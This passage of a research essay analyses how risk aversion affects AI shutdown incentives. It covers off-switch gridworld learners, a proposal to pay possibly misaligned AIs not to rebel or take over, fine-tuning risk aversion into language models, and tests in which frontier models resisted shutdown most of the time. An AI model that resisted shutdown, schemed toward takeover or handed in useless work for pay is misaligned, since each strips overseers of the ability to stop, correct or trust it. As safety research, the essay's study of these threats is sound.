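The simplest way to combine these experiments would be to change the score in one of the existing off-switch tests. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy treats each policy as a black box, runs it for multiple episodes and scores it by its average return. Scoring policies by CVaR instead would make the strategy a tail-focused learner without any new theory.

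The original warehouse would be a poor place to run it, because the button is too cheap. With the route lengths assumed earlier, an interruption costs 140 and the detour to the button costs 4. For a learner that scores whole episodes, the value of removing the interruption depends on how likely it is:

| Chance of interruption | Worth to the average learner | Worth at α = 0.1 | Who presses the button |
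|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the original) | 70 | 140 | Both |
| 1% | 1.4 | 14 | Only the tail-focused learner |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 1.4 | Neither |

The test would distinguish the two learners only if the chance of interruption lay between about 0.3% and 2.9%. Estimating CVaR when interruptions are this rare takes many episodes. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy initially ran each policy for 100 episodes. At a 1% chance of interruption, the estimated CVaR would vary by about 14 points from one evaluation to the next, more than the 10-point difference between pressing the button and leaving it alone. With 1,000 episodes, the variation falls to about 4 points.

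A Q-learner that chooses by CVaR and records executed actions should not press the button in any of the three rows. If it did, either the argument that off-policy protection survives risk aversion would be wrong, or a neural network would have broken that protection. A second run that records attempted actions would show whether this change in the log is enough to create an incentive to press the button. At a 1% chance of interruption, it should do so only for the CVaR learner.

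Lengthening the detour until the learner stops taking it would measure how much reward it would give up to avoid interruption, as with Gagne and Dayan's insurance. But interruption in this warehouse would still be decided by a coin toss. A board with workers the agent could hit, and an operator who stops it mostly when a collision is near, would test the opposite prediction, that a tail-focused learner can have more reason to keep its off switch than one that maximizes average return.

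## Risk aversion and shutdown in language models

Researchers who work on language models use "risk aversion" for two things. CVaR fine-tuning scores a model by its worst responses, much as the learners in earlier sections scored a policy by its worst returns. Resource risk aversion is a preference in which each extra dollar or hour of computing time matters less to the model than the one before, so the model turns down gambles that offer a small chance of a large gain. A model can have either without the other. Only CVaR fine-tuning is a form of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, but the more developed argument about AI systems that resist human control concerns resource risk aversion.

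### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to score well on average. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the average with CVaR, so that training concentrates on the prompts where the chatbot does worst. On those prompts, their method achieved a higher average reward than every other method they compared, including ordinary RLHF.

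Their method fixes the risk level during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes the level as an input, so a user can make it more or less cautious without retraining it.

In this kind of training, an episode is one prompt and one response. Nobody stops the model halfway, and bad episodes come from difficult prompts, which the model can't avoid, so the training gives it no reason to avoid interruption. That could change if a developer used the same objective for long tasks in which the model works with tools and an operator sometimes ends a run. A model with an adjustable risk level would then need a shutdown test at each level, because the incentive to keep or remove a switch can reverse between α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, as it did in the earlier example with crashes.

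### Paying a system not to rebel

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that AI companies should try to make their systems risk-averse in resources. A system may turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. If it pursues them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Paying it for its work would give it something to lose. But if it values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, only an offer of more than half the universe would keep it loyal.

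Diminishing value makes the offer much cheaper. Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which the utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−βw)

They write α for the coefficient, but it plays the same role as β in the entropic risk measure. An agent with this utility ranks gambles over its wealth exactly as the entropic measure does. In their running example, β = 0.01 per dollar, and the agent prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100. Its utility can never exceed 1 and is already 0.99995 at $1,000, so any further wealth adds almost nothing.

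Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the system with nothing, and it believes that the company will really pay with probability 51%. Cooperating for a payment x is then worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), against 0.5 for rebelling, and cooperation wins once x passes about $393. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of about ten cents a day. The price depends mostly on trust. In this table only the 51% row comes from Thornley and MacAskill:

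| Chance the system gives to being paid | Payment needed to prevent a rebellion with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | $70 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |

A much less cautious system, with β = 0.000001, would need about $3.9 million, or $1,000 a day. Too much caution can also lead a system to steal. Thornley and MacAskill consider a system that can either try to steal $10, with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At β = 0.01 it cooperates, but by the same calculation it steals once β passes about 0.07.

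CVaR would not give the same protection. At α = 0.1, a 51% chance of payment and a 50% chance of the universe both score 0, because the worst 10% of outcomes yield nothing in either case. At α = 0.6, rebellion scores much higher, because the worst 60% of outcomes include some in which it succeeds. A CVaR maximiser with α = 0.1 would cooperate if it were more than 90% sure of being paid and less than 90% sure of winning a rebellion.

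### What the proposal implies about shutdown

Thornley and MacAskill mention shutdown only in passing, mostly as a threat. They expect companies to shut down any system that spends its money suspiciously, and they count on a risk-averse system to be wary of this. The deterrent works only if the system would rather keep running, so the proposal relies on the same preference that makes a system difficult to switch off.

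The entropic formula from the section on single interruptions gives the size of that preference. (This calculation and the next two are new.) If the system's future pay is worth $394 and there is a 1% chance that the company shuts it down and the pay stops, a risk-neutral system would give up about $4 to remove that chance, and a CARA system with β = 0.01 would give up about $41. The CARA system would avoid precautions that might get it caught, but not safe ones, such as making itself hard to replace.

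Critics also object that the developer could cut off the pay at any time, through error or a change of policy. That risk accumulates over the years, whereas the risk of escaping is taken only once. The reply is that a CARA system is in effect short-sighted. At $10 a day, it earns its next $400 in forty days and gives little weight to what happens after that.

Whether the reply works depends on the wage. Suppose the system earns w dollars a day until shutdown, keeps what it has earned, and faces a shutdown hazard of h per day. Ignoring discounting, staying is worth about βw/(βw + h). If h is 0.1% a day and the wage is $10 a day, staying is worth 0.99, so the system stays unless its chance of escaping is above 99%. At ten cents a day, staying is worth 0.5, and a system with a 60% chance of escaping would leave. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens to thousands of times the minimum,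 though for other reasons.

A company could also pay the system to accept shutdown, which is another form of Armstrong's indifference payment. At $10 a day and the same hazard, the system's average future earnings are $10,000, but their certainty equivalent is only $461. Risk aversion therefore greatly reduces the payment needed, provided that the system loses only money and trusts the company to pay.

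Without such a payment, risk aversion over money does not remove the incentive. Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably prevent a shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and reliably cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the theorem. CARA agents maximise expected utility, so they meet the theorem's conditions on ranking gambles. The conclusion need not hold for a CVaR learner, which at α = 0.1 may be indifferent between a 40% and a 20% chance of being stopped.

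### Objections to the proposal

Thornley and MacAskill accept that no payment will deter a system that is nearly certain of winning. They hope weaker systems, or the same system earlier in its training, will take the deal and help align later systems.

A further worry is that a system which waits to attempt a takeover until it is almost sure to succeed makes no failed attempts, so nobody gets a warning. In an exchange in Forethought's newsletter, the reply to this worry is that a system which reveals its misalignment in return for payment would provide a similar warning without the damage. That seems optimistic, because people would probably take a failed takeover more seriously than a paid confession.

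Payment also works badly for tasks that people can't check, such as research on AI alignment, because a misaligned system can hand in plausible but useless work and still get paid. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. In their example, a five-year delay raises the price from $394 to about $633.

One objection is that a very risk-averse system cares enormously about catastrophes and might take over to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill address this by adding a 20% chance of catastrophe to the choice between rebelling and cooperating. A successful rebellion prevents the catastrophe, while a system that has received its payment can only soften it. The chance of an unsoftened catastrophe is 10% if the system rebels and 9.8% if it cooperates, though cooperating also leaves a 10.2% chance of a softened one. The system cooperates because it cares almost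 as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it.

The margin is small, and it depends on money being useful in a catastrophe. If money were useless there, the comparison would be 20% against 10% and the system would rebel. Money might be useless to a system that regarded its own permanent shutdown as the catastrophe.

This assumes that training can produce such preferences, and that they hold when the stakes are far higher than any a company can offer in training. Thornley and MacAskill also warn that training for risk aversion might give a model other traits, such as timidity and regretfulness, because some cautious characters in its training text have them.

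### Training on small gambles, testing on enormous ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to huge ones. They trained the open language model Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices when little was at stake, then offered it gambles with astronomically large prizes and recorded how often it chose the safer option, labelled "Cooperate".

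| Training method | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training, which adds questions whose best options are exactly equal | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs | 39% |

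The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and the effects also appeared in four other models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this caution is not yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe. If a model cooperates 70% of the time and its choices are independent, it would cooperate ten times in a row in only about 3% of cases.

In one question from the benchmark, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two options. Option a loses all of it with probability 0.14 and otherwise gains $28,000, while option b loses all of it with probability 0.22 and otherwise gains $890,000. Option b is better by about $665,000 on average. At β = 0.01, however, losing $70,000 outweighs either possible gain, so the right answer is option a, which has the smaller chance of that loss.

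Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil the same preference without showing the models any such menus. They wrote a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements. It included the CARA formula with its coefficient of 0.01, along with statements that the model is content with enough and applies its caution only to its own resources. A frozen copy of each model, with the constitution in its prompt, acted as the teacher. The model being trained, the student, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty with no constitution in its prompt, and training pushed its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's.

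The experiments tested twelve versions of the constitution on two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. All four models followed the constitution easily when it was in the prompt. After training, the Gemma students nearly matched their teachers on the benchmark, but the Qwen students improved much less. Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources…") on all four models. Including worked examples usually made the results worse.

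The benchmark format made the older methods look better than they were. When Dhoot and colleagues placed the choice within a longer task, replaced numbers with words or asked the model to act through a tool, the best students on the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. On Gemma, the older methods did as well or better. When there was no menu, models trained on menus often reverted to their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble. The larger Gemma student was instead too cautious, rejecting every favourable gamble near the point where a CARA agent should be indifferent.

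### Shutdown before and after training

Dhoot and colleagues also gave their models questionnaires before and after training, including one that measures "survival instinct". Of these experiments, this comes closest to measuring how risk-aversion training affects shutdown. Survival-instinct scores rose on some models and fell on others. Power-seeking changed modestly, and only the preference for smaller, sooner rewards rose on all four models. That preference might lead a model to give less weight to a later shutdown, though nobody tested this.

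The questionnaire records a model's statements about its own survival, not its behavior when someone tries to stop it. Dhoot and colleagues also tested how readily a model leaves an uncomfortable conversation, and their welfare measures, which include this test, changed little. But the model ends the episode itself, so the test doesn't measure resistance to interruption either.

The constitution also complicates any inference, because it says the model prefers reliable pay to gambling on more through "risky or unsanctioned means". If a trained model did resist shutdown less, the cause might be its respect for rules rather than its attitude to risk. Dhoot and colleagues' control constitutions would help separate the two, because even the risk-seeking one forbids the model to go around its operators.

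### How models behave in shutdown tests

Thorstad considers the study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive test of actual shutdown behaviour. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to go on answering. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

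An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others cut its rate to 2%.

Thorstad grants that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and sees little reason to doubt that future ones will too unless developers intervene. But he denies that the evidence shows they would resist while causing an existential catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which the models could do no significant harm, and a single model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply with the shutdown, and also when the models were told they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace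 them.

That last result matters most here, because a model that valued its own survival should resist more on learning that it faces permanent replacement. These models stopped resisting, which fits the idea that they had been trying to finish the task under conflicting instructions. Thorstad's point about the single model is weaker, since all three of the most capable models resisted almost every time until someone told them not to. The models tested also date from 2025, and newer ones may resist more or less.

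### Why results for small learners do not carry over

In the gridworlds, a learner avoided interruption because interruptions had lowered its value estimates over many episodes. The models in the shutdown tests were not learning during the test, and their behaviour may not come from past interruptions. Adding one sentence to the prompt took GPT-5 from resisting most of the time to never resisting, but a learner that acts from a table of Q-values cannot be instructed this way.

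The training methods differ too. The theorems about learners that ignore overrides depend on which next action the update uses. Dhoot and colleagues trained student models to copy a teacher's probabilities, without rewards, next actions or a Bellman equation. RLHF does use reward, but usually through policy-gradient methods, which the 2016 proofs do not cover. A tabular learner also stores what it learns about each state separately, whereas training a language model on one kind of situation can change its behavior in others. For example, training on questions about money changed how Dhoot and colleagues' models answered questions about patience.

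For the same reasons, the price formulas do not predict what a particular language model will do. They require the loss from a stop, measured in whatever the model has preferences over, and nobody knows that figure or whether one exists. But if training really gives a model CARA preferences over money, its choices between known gambles still follow from them, whatever kind of machine it is.

A shutdown test could check this by comparing Dhoot and colleagues' models with their risk-neutral controls. Suppose the experimenter offers a model $40 for complying with a shutdown and lets it believe that resisting would bring it $10,000 if it succeeded. A risk-neutral model should resist until the chance of failure passes 99.6%, while a CARA model with β = 0.01 should comply once that chance passes 67%. If both behaved the same when the chance of failure was between 67% and 99.6%, the caution that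 the risk-averse models show on a benchmark would not extend to their own shutdown.
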